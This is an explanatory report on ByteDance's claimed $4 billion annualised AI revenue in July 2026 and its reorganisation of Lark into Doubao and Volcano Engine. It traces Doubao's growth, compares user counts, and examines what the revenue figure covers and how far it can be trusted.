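# ByteDance's $4 billion in annual AI revenue and the merger of Lark into Doubao

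## What did ByteDance announce in July 2026, and what are Doubao, Lark and Volcano Engine?

ByteDance is the Beijing technology company behind the short-video app Douyin and its international version, TikTok. On 30 July 2026 it announced that its large-model business, which sells the use of AI programs that generate text, images and video, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $4 billion a year. The same day it split up Lark, its workplace app for chat, documents and meetings, called Feishu in China. Lark's product team joined the group that makes Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot, while its marketing, sales and customer-service staff joined Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud-computing unit. ByteDance said it wanted the three businesses to work more closely on products for companies, and that Lark's existing products and services would not change. It also said the $4 billion exceeded the combined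 figure for all other Chinese model developers, but Caixin (2026) noted that it did not say which companies it had counted. *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the South China Morning Post called this the largest AI revenue any Chinese company had publicly claimed.

### A private company and its numbers

AI sales are still a small part of ByteDance's business. The company took in about $120 billion in the first half of 2026, about 30% more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's first-half net profit reportedly fell to $20 billion* (2026). At that rate, its annual revenue would be about $240 billion, and the $4 billion from AI would be less than 2% of it.

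Advertising and shopping bring in most of ByteDance's money. 虎嗅网's *字节，已经是最大的互联网公司* (2026) lists its three main businesses in China as advertising, e-commerce, and local services such as restaurant deals sold in apps. Douyin earns more than half of the group's revenue. Markets abroad, chiefly through TikTok, supply over 30%, a record share, according to 信報's *字節跳動上半年純利據報降 營收按年增30%*. Under pressure from the American government, ByteDance kept only 19.9% of a new venture that runs TikTok in the United States, but its own American subsidiaries still handle e-commerce, advertising and marketing, as The Bamboo Works' *TikTok is ByteDance's global operation* explains.

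None of these totals comes from published accounts. ByteDance has never listed its shares on a stock exchange, so it doesn't have to issue audited financial statements on a fixed schedule and can choose what to disclose and when. It chose to disclose the $4 billion figure, and the South China Morning Post also saw an internal memo about the reorganisation. The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reported the first-half results, citing three people with knowledge of them. The Information's *ByteDance to Buy Back Shares at $400 Billion Valuation* drew on a letter to shareholders that the publication saw in November. Two months before that letter, CapLight, a firm that tracks private share trading, had valued ByteDance at about $630 billion.

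Profit figures can differ even more. In April 2026, mainland Chinese media reported that ByteDance's net profit for 2025 had fallen by more than 70%. The South China Morning Post had no accounts to consult, so it estimated the 2025 profit at around $10 billion, based on a reported profit of about $33 billion for 2024, according to the website index.vn. In September, however, 信報 put the 2025 profit at $42 billion, up 27%.

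Both numbers may be right. The Standard's *ByteDance profit plunges over 70pc in 2025 on surging AI spending* summarises a post by Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, responding to the April reports. Li said that the reported figure, which follows international accounting standards, reflected investment in new businesses and swings in the cost of preferred stock and share options, and that profit had grown once these swings were excluded. Such charges can rise sharply when a company's own shares gain value, even though no cash leaves the business. Since $42 billion is 27% more than $33 billion, the September figure probably excludes them, but ByteDance has not published which items each figure includes.

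### What customers do with the three products, and how they pay

Doubao is a chatbot like ChatGPT. ByteDance launched it in August 2023, and people can use it to ask questions, search the web, or make images and video, according to Fortune. Doubao is also the name of the family of AI models behind the chatbot, which other businesses can pay to use in their own products, such as assistants.

Doubao's size is usually given in monthly active users, who open the app at least once in a month, and daily active users, who open it on a given day. The research firm QuestMobile counted 382 million monthly users in June 2026. 虎嗅网's *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (2026) cites a report of about 200 million daily users in the first half of the year. If the two counts are comparable, roughly half of monthly users open the app on any given day. Neither count is a good measure of revenue, since a student who asks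 one free question in June adds as much to the monthly total as a subscriber who uses the app every day.

Most Doubao users pay nothing. On 24 June 2026 ByteDance added a professional version for office tasks, with monthly subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan (roughly $10, $29 and $74), according to 虎嗅网's *字节越来越善变了* (2026). The free version remained available.

Lark is workplace software, similar to Slack with an office suite and video calls added. Employees can use it to message colleagues, write shared documents, keep project records in a table that several people can edit, join video meetings and send expense claims to a manager for approval. ByteDance decided to build it for its own staff at the end of 2016, after trying the products then on the market, and started with software for communication and writing. The Chinese name alludes to an old phrase for sending letters by pigeon. ByteDance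 opened Lark to outside customers in 2019.

Lark charges by the seat, which means a customer pays a subscription fee for each employee who has an account, however much that employee uses it. Software sold this way, which runs on the seller's computers and reaches the customer over the internet, is called software-as-a-service, or SaaS. 丁 (2026), in *年化收入超30亿的飞书，成了豆包和火山的“小弟”*, citing the magazine Caijing, puts Lark's annualised revenue for 2025 at more than 3 billion yuan, or about $440 million, and reports that the rate more than doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2026. More than nine in ten of Lark's new customers in that quarter bought its AI products at the same time, according to 李 (2026), in *字节跳动调整AI业务组织 整合飞书、豆包与火山引擎To B能力*.

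Volcano Engine's customers are mostly companies with their own programmers. They rent computing power from it or connect their software to ByteDance's models, and pay according to how much they use. In June 2026, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told a Volcano Engine conference that renting out models was becoming one of the group's basic businesses.

Doubao, Lark and Volcano Engine already overlapped when ByteDance announced the split. Lark's product team had done much of the work on a business edition of Doubao, which some Lark customers were testing. *字节跳动To B战略升级* (杨, 2026) says employees can use this edition to get answers from their company's knowledge base, and that it connects to Lark's documents, spreadsheets, meetings and group chats without extra installation. TechNode's *ByteDance restructures AI business, merging Doubao and Feishu product teams* (2026) reports that Volcano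 Engine's new sales organisation, the Creativity Service Platform, sells both rented models and subscription software. One salesperson can therefore offer a company Lark subscriptions and model use together.

### From a company's app to a model and back

Suppose a customer of an online clothing shop types a question about a late parcel into the help window in the shop's app. The shop has no AI model of its own, so its software sends a request over the internet to Volcano Engine through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format that one program uses to call on another. The request contains the question, the customer's order record and some standing instructions from the shop, such as to be brief and never to promise a refund. It also includes the name of the model the shop wants to use and a key that identifies the shop's account.

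In the data centre, Volcano Engine's software checks the key and passes the text to a machine running the model. The text is first split into tokens, which CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) defines as the smallest units that an AI system processes when it handles text. A token may be a short word, part of a longer one, or one or two Chinese characters, and models can break up images and video in a similar way. The model uses the tokens in the request to compute a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats this until the answer is complete. The answer goes back through the API to the shop's app, which displays it. The whole process usually takes a few seconds, and the customer may never learn that ByteDance was involved.

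Meanwhile, a meter has counted the input and output tokens. At invented prices of 2 yuan per million input tokens and 8 yuan per million output tokens, a 600-token request would cost the shop 0.0012 yuan and a 100-token answer 0.0008 yuan, or 0.002 yuan in all. A million such questions would cost 2,000 yuan. This arrangement is called model-as-a-service, or MaaS. The seller owns the chips and runs the model, and the buyer pays for each use, usually by the token.

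A question about a late parcel needs one answer, but a request to exchange a jacket for the next size up takes several steps. Someone, or some program, has to find the order, check the stock, create a return label, book the new delivery and write to the customer. An AI agent is a program that uses a model and other software to carry out a task like this. The model first produces an instruction to look up the order. The shop's system runs the search and sends the result back to the model, along with everything that came before, and the model then produces the next instruction. Doubao Work, an office agent that ByteDance launched on 25 August 2026, works in the same way. It splits a job into parts, uses tools and, if the user allows it, operates the computer, according to Lv (2026), in *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*.

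Agents use far more tokens than chatbots because the model has to receive the growing history again at every step. In the jacket example, if the first request is again 600 tokens long and each step adds 300 tokens of instructions and results, the five requests come to 600, 900, 1,200, 1,500 and 1,800 tokens. That is 6,000 tokens of input, ten times as much as for the parcel, though many sellers discount the repeated part. A business that charges by the token can therefore earn much more from a customer that moves from a chatbot to an agent, even if that customer serves no more shoppers than before.

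ByteDance also publicizes token counts, which are easy to mistake for sales. The company said its Doubao models handled more than 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai, said this total includes the Doubao chatbot and ByteDance's other internal uses as well as outside customers, 虎嗅网 reports. Questions from free Doubao users therefore raise the total without increasing what Volcano Engine bills other companies.

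### What a rate of $4 billion a year means

Annualised revenue scales up what a business earned in a recent period to a full year. A shop that earns 10 in June has an annualised revenue of 120, even if it earned only 5 in each month from January to May and so has taken in 35 over half a year. It will earn 120 over the next twelve months only if they match June on average. The estimate is too high if June was the month of the summer sale, and may be too low if the shop is still growing quickly.

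ByteDance's AI revenue rate of $4 billion a year corresponds to about $330 million a month, or around $11 million a day. The company based the calculation on average customer consumption, so how meaningful the figure is depends on which uses it counted.

The usual abbreviation, ARR, has two meanings. Software companies have long used it for annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of subscriptions that customers have already signed. 财新网's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026) uses it for ByteDance to mean an annualised run rate, which doesn't require subscriptions. A firm that has signed up for 300 Lark seats until next summer will almost certainly pay for them, but the clothing shop can send half as many requests to Volcano Engine next month, or switch to another company's cheaper model, without changing the rate calculated from its July bill.

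## How did Doubao grow from a 2023 project into China's most used chatbot?

Doubao began as an internal experiment code-named Grace, and ByteDance started late. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Baidu and Alibaba released their own models in early 2023. According to an article on NetEase, ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, told staff in January 2024 that GPT, the model family behind ChatGPT, had not come up in the company's twice-yearly technical reviews until 2023, although the first GPT dated from 2018. Less than three years after its launch, Doubao had more monthly users than its two nearest rivals combined.

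### From Grace to Doubao

ByteDance set up a laboratory for language processing and machine learning in 2016, and Douyin's system for choosing videos depends on AI (中国电子报, 2023). ByteDance's work on language models was much smaller. *China’s ByteDance Sets Up New Division Focusing on AI Applications* (Liao and Zhu, 2023) describes a team of around ten people under the company's search division.

In June 2023 a ByteDance representative called Grace an experiment "still in its infancy". Only a select group of employees could try it, and one of them said it was inside Lark, according to Feng in *TikTok owner ByteDance is testing ChatGPT-like chatbot*. Testers saw a pop-up message saying that it used several language models, according to Bloomberg's *TikTok-Owner Tests ChatGPT-Style Bot After Joining China AI Race* (2023). By August anyone with a company email address could log in through a separate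 website. Some employees were unimpressed. A ByteDance representative admitted that Grace was immature and behind the leading chatbots overseas, according to a report by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that Jiang cites in *TikTok owner ByteDance ratchets up internal test of AI chatbot ‘Grace’*.

ByteDance opened Doubao, which ran on a model called Skylark, to the public on 17 August 2023. Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Its First Large-scale AI Conversation Product “Dou Bao”* reports that the chatbot was previously called Grace. The new name means bean-paste bun. People could use Doubao on the web or an Android phone without an invitation code, and an iPhone version was on the way, according to *TikTok Parent Company ByteDance Releases Generative AI Chatbot Dou Bao in China* (2023).

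Who built the chatbot is harder to establish. The tester's remark about Lark may mean only that Grace ran inside the Lark app, not that Lark's staff wrote it. In late November 2023, three months after the launch, 36Kr reported that ByteDance had recently founded Flow, the division that now makes Doubao. Liao and Zhu add that key staff moved to Flow from Lark and Douyin. A Flow job advertisement described an "AI innovation business team", according to ChainCatcher's *ByteDance has established a new AI department called Flow* (2023). It is unconfirmed whether a separate AI innovation unit in Shanghai also worked on Doubao.

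Accounts of the leadership differ too. The November 2023 reports name Zhu Wenjia, who ran the large-model team, as the head of Flow, and Hong Dingkun, a vice-president of technology, as the head of its engineering. By early 2024 Zhu Jun, a vice-president who had founded the video app Musical.ly and later run TikTok, was responsible for Flow's products, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Gathers Multiple Executives to Increase AI R&D*. TAIBO's *ByteFlow team adjustment* (2025) puts Zhu Jun in charge of Flow from March 2023, eight months before Flow existed according to the other reports. That date may refer to the start of ByteDance's work on AI products, before Flow had a name.

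In September 2025 Zhao Qi took over Doubao's phone and computer apps, reporting to Zhu Jun. Zhao had once run ByteDance's growth centre and more recently managed personnel for its AI teams. TAIBO reported that Qi Junyuan, a former head of Lark's products, oversaw Doubao's computer app, and that Tong Yao, who was still a Lark product manager, began reporting partly to Zhao. Ten months later, ByteDance moved the whole Lark product team under Zhao.

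### Seed trains the models and Flow makes the apps

ByteDance divides its AI work between a research division, Seed, and a product division, Flow. When someone asks Doubao a question aloud, Seed's models recognise the speech and produce the answer. Flow designed the app around them, including where the microphone button sits and what happens when the user interrupts. Volcano Engine sells Seed's models to other companies, so a better model can help both that business and the free chatbot. A smaller division, Stone, makes tools for programmers who build agents, according to TMTPost's *AI 重构公司，字节肢解飞书，豆包接驳抖音*.

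Sources disagree about when Seed began. SCMP's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* gives early 2023, while Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* dates both Seed and Flow to the end of that year. The dates could both be right if a research team formed early in 2023 and became a separate division some months later.

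In February 2025 Seed recruited Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, to lead its basic research. Wu reported directly to Liang Rubo rather than to Zhu Wenjia, who then headed Seed. Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development* later described Wu and Zhu as joint leaders and put the combined staff of Seed, Flow and Stone at nearly 2,500.

Seed has since organised part of its work around Doubao's uses. In 2026 it created one team to adapt models for office tasks and agents and another for everyday conversation, TechNode reported. Both do post-training, which means further training a model for particular kinds of work after it has learned from a vast body of data.

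In June 2026, ByteDance also began moving its data staff, including some from Flow, into a new division. Its managers had ruled out distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another, often stronger, model, so Seed needs more data of its own. More than 1,000 people helped evaluate data just for Seedance, ByteDance's video model, according to Cheng.

### What brought people to the app

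Doubao was entirely free until June 2026, whereas Baidu began charging for its Ernie Bot much earlier. In May 2024, Ernie was the only one of China's five leading chatbots with a paid subscription, and it had earned less than $500,000 from users since its launch in March 2023, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower cited in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* (Zhang, 2024). Doubao launched five months after Ernie but was already ahead in iPhone downloads, with almost 9 million in the year to April 2024 against Ernie's 8 million. Baidu made Ernie free again in April 2025.

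ByteDance could also advertise Doubao to Douyin's users, who numbered about 700 million according to The Star's *How TikTok’s parent, ByteDance, became an AI powerhouse* (2025). ByteDance built Doubao's features into Douyin and promoted the chatbot as a contact in users' message lists, according to *ByteDance’s AI Legacy and Strategy* in the newsletter aiproem. Douyin users could therefore try Doubao without first looking for a chatbot.

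Counterpoint Research's *How ByteDance Cracked the Code for Consumer AI in China* argues that this kind of distribution matters more than having the best technology, but distribution can't be the whole explanation. Tencent owns WeChat, which has more than a billion users, yet its chatbot Yuanbao had 49.8 million monthly users in June 2026, about an eighth of Doubao's total, according to QuestMobile figures in Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026). Tencent also put AI into WeChat, and a count of Yuanbao app users may miss people who use AI there. Douyin was also already enormous in November 2023, when Doubao had only 1.3 million daily users.

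The app also became more useful over the same period. At launch it could converse in text and images and offered characters with different personalities. In August 2024 ByteDance upgraded its image and speech models, which gave Doubao a more expressive voice and pictures closer to Chinese taste, according to aiproem. The analyst Grace Shao told Fortune that ByteDance's strength was images and other visual work rather than text models.

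ByteDance replaced Skylark in May 2024 with a family of models also called Doubao. According to aiproem, one of them ranked second to OpenAI's GPT-4 among closed models in the objective part of FlagEval, an outside test. Doubao 1.6, released in June 2025, could process 256,000 tokens at once, roughly the length of a long novel, and switch automatically to slower, step-by-step reasoning when a question required it. It could also operate buttons and menus on a screen, which agents need to do to use ordinary software. ByteDance released Doubao 2.0 in February 2026 for more complex tasks, according to Caixin (2026).

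ByteDance was improving the app and promoting it at the same time, so it is unclear how much each of these changes contributed. Better models alone probably don't explain Doubao's lead, since Fortune usually credits DeepSeek, Alibaba or start-ups such as Moonshot AI with the strongest Chinese language models.

### DeepSeek takes the lead and loses it

Doubao was China's most used AI app until DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1, which worked through problems at length before answering, made DeepSeek famous around the world. According to aiproem, QuestMobile counted 190 million monthly users for DeepSeek's app and 110 million for Doubao in the first quarter of 2025.

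Tencent, Baidu and other companies put DeepSeek's model into their own apps, but ByteDance kept Doubao on its own models and continued to promote it through Douyin. In April 2025 Doubao passed DeepSeek on Apple's chart of free apps in China, ranking second behind Hongguo, a ByteDance app for short dramas. By October, Doubao had 11.4 million downloads in a month and DeepSeek had 2.2 million, according to a column on Magzter. Doubao slipped to third on Apple's chart in February 2026, during its rivals' Lunar New Year campaigns.

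Doubao doesn't seem to have lost many users to DeepSeek. Many people who rushed to try DeepSeek had never used a chatbot before, and they may then have tried others. By June 2026, DeepSeek had 130 million monthly users, 60 million fewer than in early 2025, while Doubao had 382 million, according to QuestMobile. Alibaba's Qwen had also passed DeepSeek, with 167 million. Some of the users DeepSeek lost may still use its model through other companies' apps.

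### How many people use Doubao?

The published figures come from ByteDance, research firms and unnamed insiders. The daily figure for early 2026 is from *All-in on AI* (2026), an AFP article in The Star. The December 2025 figure is less reliable than the others because it comes from an AI-generated summary published with Caixin's *In Depth* (2026).

| Date | Doubao's users | Who counted | Reported by |
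|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 1.3 million daily | Not stated | aiproem |
| December 2023 | 2 million monthly | Unnamed sources | Pandaily |
| January 2024 | About 4 million monthly | Unnamed sources | Pandaily |
| Spring 2024 | Over 4 million monthly, Apple devices only | Sensor Tower | Zhang |
| May 2024 | 26 million monthly, phones and computers | ByteDance | Zhang |
| First quarter of 2025 | 110 million monthly | QuestMobile | aiproem |
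| December 2025 | 227 million monthly | Not stated | Caixin |
| February 2026 | Over 100 million daily | Not stated | The Star |
| First half of 2026 | 200 million daily | LatePost, a Chinese business outlet | 虎嗅网 |
| June 2026 | 382.3 million monthly | QuestMobile | Caixin |

All the figures point to fast growth, but they don't form a single series. For example, the entries for spring and May 2024 imply that Doubao grew more than sixfold within weeks. Most of that jump comes from the change of source. Sensor Tower's research left out Android app stores, while ByteDance included all kinds of phones and computers.

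A company can count the accounts or devices that connect to its own servers. An outside firm usually has to estimate users from a sample of phones or from app-store records, and may miss people who use a chatbot in a web browser or inside another app. One may also count a person with a phone and a laptop as one user, while the other counts two. The totals can therefore differ widely without either being wrong. But only an outside firm can apply the same method to every app in the market.

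Going from 100 million daily users in February to 382 million monthly users in June doesn't mean that the audience almost quadrupled, because daily and monthly figures measure different things even when they come from the same source. If 30 people each open an app once in June, all on different days, it has 30 monthly users but only one daily user. If all 30 open it every day, it has 30 monthly users and 30 daily users.

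Dividing daily users by monthly users shows how often people come back, provided that both counts cover the same period and use the same method. The figures for Doubao don't, so the drop in its ratio from 65% to 52% isn't good evidence that people became less attached to the app. The 65% comes from 1.3 million daily users in November 2023 and the 2 million monthly users reported for December. The 52% comes from a LatePost news report of 200 million daily users in early 2026, which covers half a year, and the research firm QuestMobile's monthly total for June. LatePost's figure could also be either an average or the highest day of the half-year, which would affect the ratio.

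QuestMobile counted users of all three apps for the same month, so its figures are the safest for comparing them. By its count, Doubao had 2.3 times as many monthly users as Qwen and 2.9 times as many as DeepSeek in June 2026, and Doubao's total had grown about three and a half times since the first quarter of 2025. Someone who uses all three apps is counted in all three totals, so adding them would overstate the number of people in China who use chatbots.

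## What does the $4 billion count, and how reliable is it?

ByteDance released the figure in a single sentence on the morning of 30 July 2026. 财新网, citing ByteDance, reported that the company's large-model business had reached annualised revenue of $4 billion, based on average consumption in July. ByteDance didn't break the figure down by product. It also gave no figure for an earlier month, so outsiders can't work out how fast the business was growing.

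Other reports are vaguer about the number's source. 杨, who reproduces more of the announcement, introduces the number with a Chinese phrase meaning "it is understood", which reporters often use when they don't name a source. It is unclear whether the internal memo that the South China Morning Post saw contained the $4 billion, because Stanciuc's summary of the newspaper's article mentions the memo only in connection with the plan for Lark. The number almost certainly came from ByteDance, though, since Caixin's English report also attributes it to the company.

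ByteDance calculated the $4 billion by scaling up what customers used in July to a full year, but the English-language press described the figure in ways that mean different things. *ByteDance merges Lark with Doubao after AI revenue hits US$4B run rate* (Li, 2026) used "run rate", the term closest to Caixin's. The South China Morning Post's headline called it "projected AI revenue", and Semafor also called it a projection, which a reader could mistake for a forecast that ByteDance had not made. Stanciuc wrote that ByteDance "now makes about $4bn a year from AI", as if it had already earned the money over twelve months, which ByteDance had not claimed.

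ByteDance can't have used data for the whole of July, because 杨's article appeared at ten in the morning on 30 July, almost two days before the month ended. It probably took average daily consumption up to some date late in the month and multiplied it by 365.

### What the figure covers

TMTPost gives the most precise definition of the $4 billion. The figure includes revenue from model-as-a-service and AI subscriptions, but excludes Volcano Engine's basic cloud services and Lark's ordinary seat licences. For example, it includes what an online shop pays Volcano Engine for a model that answers customers, but not what the shop pays for a server to store product photos or for its employees' Lark accounts. TMTPost doesn't say who supplied this definition or whether the figure includes Lark's AI add-ons.

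A second account, 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%*, mostly agrees. According to its summary of a report by the research group Epoch AI, the ByteDance figure mainly reflects model-as-a-service revenue, not all of the company's AI business. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026) says instead that the figure also covers cloud computing and related businesses. Both articles cover six Chinese companies, put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion, and use mid-September data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. They probably draw on the same research, which one of them has probably misread.

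The size of the figure favours the narrower definition. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, $4 billion a year is about 2.3 billion yuan a month. Volcano Engine's head, Tan Dai, said in June that the video model Seedance brought in more than half of model-as-a-service revenue, according to Cheng in *Volcano Engine bets better models, not lower prices*. LatePost put Seedance's revenue at over 1 billion yuan a month, 虎嗅网 reports. If Seedance earned only a little more than that, all model services earned around 2 billion yuan a month at most. Some growth by July and some subscription revenue would be enough to reach 2.3 billion, which leaves little room for general cloud revenue.

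### What ByteDance has not disclosed

ByteDance has not said whether the $4 billion includes payments from its own apps. Suppose Douyin uses a Doubao model to write captions and Volcano Engine charges it 100 yuan. Volcano Engine can record 100 yuan of revenue, but the group has earned nothing, because the money only moved from one unit to another. Audited group accounts would remove such payments, but a figure for one line of business might still include them.

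ByteDance can't have counted all of its internal use at outside prices, because the 27.2 billion yuan it reported is too low. The June count of 180 trillion tokens a day includes ByteDance's own use. 虎嗅网 estimates that a year of tokens at that rate would be worth 33 to 66 billion yuan, even at the lower end of Volcano Engine's prices for outside customers. The reported revenue is below that range, at about 0.41 yuan per million tokens. ByteDance could still have counted part of its internal use, or all of it at a steep discount.

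The word "consumption" is also ambiguous. Cloud customers often pay into an account in advance, or receive free credits to try a service, and then draw down the balance as they use it. If a customer uses 1,000 yuan of model time at list price but covers 300 yuan of it with free credits, its consumption could be 1,000 or 700 yuan, depending on whether the credits count. ByteDance hasn't explained how it treated credits or volume discounts, or how it counted monthly subscriptions as consumption.

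Sales abroad could make a bigger difference. Tan told Cheng that overseas markets accounted for almost half of Seedance's business. If he meant revenue, and Seedance brings in more than half of model-as-a-service revenue, then roughly a quarter of that revenue comes from outside China. ByteDance referred to its large-model business without naming a territory, so the $4 billion probably includes overseas sales, but this is an inference, and it affects something like $1 billion a year.

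ByteDance also hasn't said how it counts revenue from other developers' models. When a customer pays ByteDance 100 yuan to use another company's model and ByteDance passes on 40, ByteDance can report revenue of 100 or 60. If it reports 100 and the other company reports 40, any industry total that adds the two will count the 40 twice.

ByteDance has published nothing like the explanation OpenAI gave when it announced annual recurring revenue of $10 billion in June 2025. According to a news report quoted in a post by the programmer Simon Willison, an OpenAI spokesperson said the figure included ChatGPT's consumer and business products and sales through the API, but excluded licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals.

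### From a July rate to a year's revenue

An annualised rate can differ widely from the revenue of any actual year. Suppose, as an invented example, that ByteDance's AI revenue was $58 million in August 2025 and rose by $25 million every month, reaching $333 million in July 2026. The annualised rate in July would be twelve times that month's revenue, or $4 billion. Revenue for the twelve months through July would be $2.35 billion, because every earlier month was smaller. Revenue over the following twelve months would depend on how the monthly figure changed.

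| Invented path after July 2026 | Revenue, August 2026 to July 2027 |
|---|---|
| Keeps rising by $25 million a month | $5.95 billion |
| Stays at $333 million a month | $4.0 billion |
| Falls by $15 million a month | $2.83 billion |

ByteDance's actual revenue for the twelve months to July was almost certainly well below $4 billion. Volcano Engine's model-as-a-service business took in about 1.5 billion yuan in the whole of 2025, according to figures from the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, cited by 虎嗅网. Even if all of that came after July 2025, ByteDance would have needed another 25.7 billion yuan in the first seven months of 2026 to reach 27.2 billion yuan ($4 billion). That is an average of 3.7 billion yuan a month, much more than the 2.3 billion it was earning in July. The two figures may not cover quite the same products, but only a very large difference in scope could explain a gap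 of this size.

Usage was also rising quickly before July. According to CnTechPost, Volcano Engine passed 100 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, after an increase of more than 60% in under two months. ByteDance reported 180 trillion in June. Cheng gives an increase of only 50% since the end of 2025, which is probably a mistake because it implies a starting point of 120 trillion, above the March figure. Tan expected the growth to continue and said the market for model services was still growing five- to tenfold each year. If he is right, the July rate will understate revenue over the next twelve months. The token counts are weaker evidence of revenue growth because they include free use.

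Using July may also slightly overstate the annual figure, probably by only a few per cent. Tan said that Seedance handles more than twice as much work on weekdays as at weekends. July has no Chinese public holidays, so a larger share of its days are working days than in a full year, which includes the Lunar New Year and October breaks.

Volcano Engine's sales target for 2026 provides another check on the $4 billion. 36Kr's interviewer had heard in June that the latest target for model services was 15 billion yuan. Tan wouldn't discuss the number but confirmed that the company had raised its original target. If revenue stayed at the July rate, ByteDance would take in 13.6 billion yuan from July to December, so the first half of the year would need to contribute only 1.4 billion to meet the target. Seedance alone reportedly earned over 1 billion in a single month. Either Volcano Engine was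 on course to beat its target easily, or the $4 billion includes revenue that the target doesn't, such as Doubao subscriptions.

### How much of it recurs?

China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) calls ARR a key measure for subscription businesses, but most of ByteDance's AI revenue doesn't come from subscriptions. A studio making a drama series may generate thousands of clips with Seedance in July and none in September, when it is editing, but its July spending is still multiplied by twelve in the annualised figure.

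Tan argues that such customers stay. Volcano Engine had 100 customers in December 2025 that had each used more than a trillion tokens, and in June Tan said that practically none of them had left. By then, the number of customers above that threshold had doubled to 200. This is good evidence that large customers find the models useful, but it doesn't show how steadily they spend. The trillion tokens are a running total, so a customer that has passed the mark can never fall below it, and one that cut its use by 80% would still count as having stayed.

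Tan also accepts that the strength of the tie depends on how a customer uses a model. A company that uses one only to help its programmers write code faster can switch easily. Switching is harder when the model is part of a security system or a production line, because the company has to rebuild and test whatever depends on it.

The Epoch AI report that 张 summarises shows how quickly usage can move. The Chinese developer Zhipu put its GLM 5.3 Flash model on OpenRouter on 26 August 2026 and released the model's weights, the files needed to run it. Within a day, twelve other companies were selling access. By 15 September, Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter had fallen from 88% to 22%, although total use of the model had grown. ByteDance is less exposed because other companies can't run its closed Doubao models. But its customers can still switch to a different model, which may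 require only small changes to a program that reaches models through an API.

### How far can the figure be trusted?

The best reason to take the $4 billion seriously is that it fits what was known before ByteDance announced it. The reported revenue of Seedance, Tan's account of its share and the raised sales target all suggest a business earning about 2 billion yuan a month by mid-2026. These numbers come from ByteDance executives or journalists' unnamed sources, so they aren't fully independent of the company, but they became public at different times and for different purposes. ByteDance also stated which month it based the figure on, which makes the claim more specific than a promise about future sales.

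There are also good reasons for caution, since no auditor has checked the figure and ByteDance chose both the definition and the month. July was favourable because Volcano Engine had begun selling Seedance 2.0 through its API three months earlier, and Doubao had introduced paid subscriptions a few weeks earlier. ByteDance also released the figure on the day it moved Lark's sales staff into Volcano Engine. The large number and the claim to have outsold all domestic rivals combined helped it justify the change to employees and customers.

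The figure has since appeared in research reports, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, published in September, compares Chinese and American AI companies. It puts ByteDance at about $4 billion for July, out of $10.7 billion for seven Chinese developers, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Epoch AI's figure for ByteDance is also about $4 billion. Both figures probably come from ByteDance's own announcement rather than new measurements. The rough size of the business is therefore much better supported than the exact number.

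### Newer figures

ByteDance does not seem to have updated the company-wide figure by early December 2026. In late November, *China’s tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) still used Rhodium Group's total of $10.7 billion, which includes ByteDance's July rate.

On 18 November, ByteDance announced that Doubao Work, its office agent, had passed 2 billion yuan in annual recurring revenue from business customers (李, 2026, *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元*). That is about $290 million, or 7% of the $4 billion annual rate from July. Adding the two figures would not give a correct November total, because some of these customers may previously have paid for other ByteDance AI products included in the July figure, and the rest of the business will have changed since then. Doubao Work also began offering models from Moonshot AI, Zhipu and DeepSeek on 12 November, and ByteDance hasn't said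 whether its revenue figure includes the money it pays to those companies.

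## Which products bring in the money?

ByteDance's video model, Seedance, is probably its largest source of AI revenue. Seedance brings in more than half of what Volcano Engine earns by selling access to models, and those sales make up most of the $4 billion. Volcano Engine's other models and subscriptions to ByteDance's own apps supply most of the rest, while models built into cars bring in much less. ByteDance has published no breakdown, so this account relies on executives' remarks, market research and figures journalists obtained from unnamed sources. Most of the figures date from between March and July 2026, when sales were changing quickly.

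### Model sales on Volcano Engine

At the end of 2025, Volcano Engine planned to earn 10 billion yuan from model-as-a-service in 2026. It then raised the target almost every month, reaching 15 billion yuan in April, according to Cheng in *ByteDance raises Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue target on Seedance 2.0 growth*. The April target was ten times its 2025 model-as-a-service revenue. These are targets rather than actual revenue, but the frequent increases suggest that sales were running ahead of plan.

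Models had been a small part of Volcano Engine's business. 钛媒体's *AI狂飙下，2026年云厂商开启Token卡位战* cites a report that put the unit's total 2025 revenue at about 20 billion yuan. If that is right, model access brought in only 7 or 8% of it. Salespeople had a strong incentive to raise that share. According to Cheng's *How ByteDance's Volcano Engine holds nearly half of China's MaaS market*, a model sale counted several times as much towards their performance as an ordinary cloud sale of the same value.

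环球网's *Seedance 2.5将于7月上线,服务具身智能、工业制造等产业场景* reports that in June 2026 Volcano Engine cited data from the research firm IDC giving it 49.5% of China's public-cloud MaaS market. The figure is a share of tokens, not revenue. IDC counted the 1,944 trillion tokens that companies used in 2025 when they called models through public clouds. It excluded ByteDance's own use, including the Doubao chatbot, Douyin and Lark.

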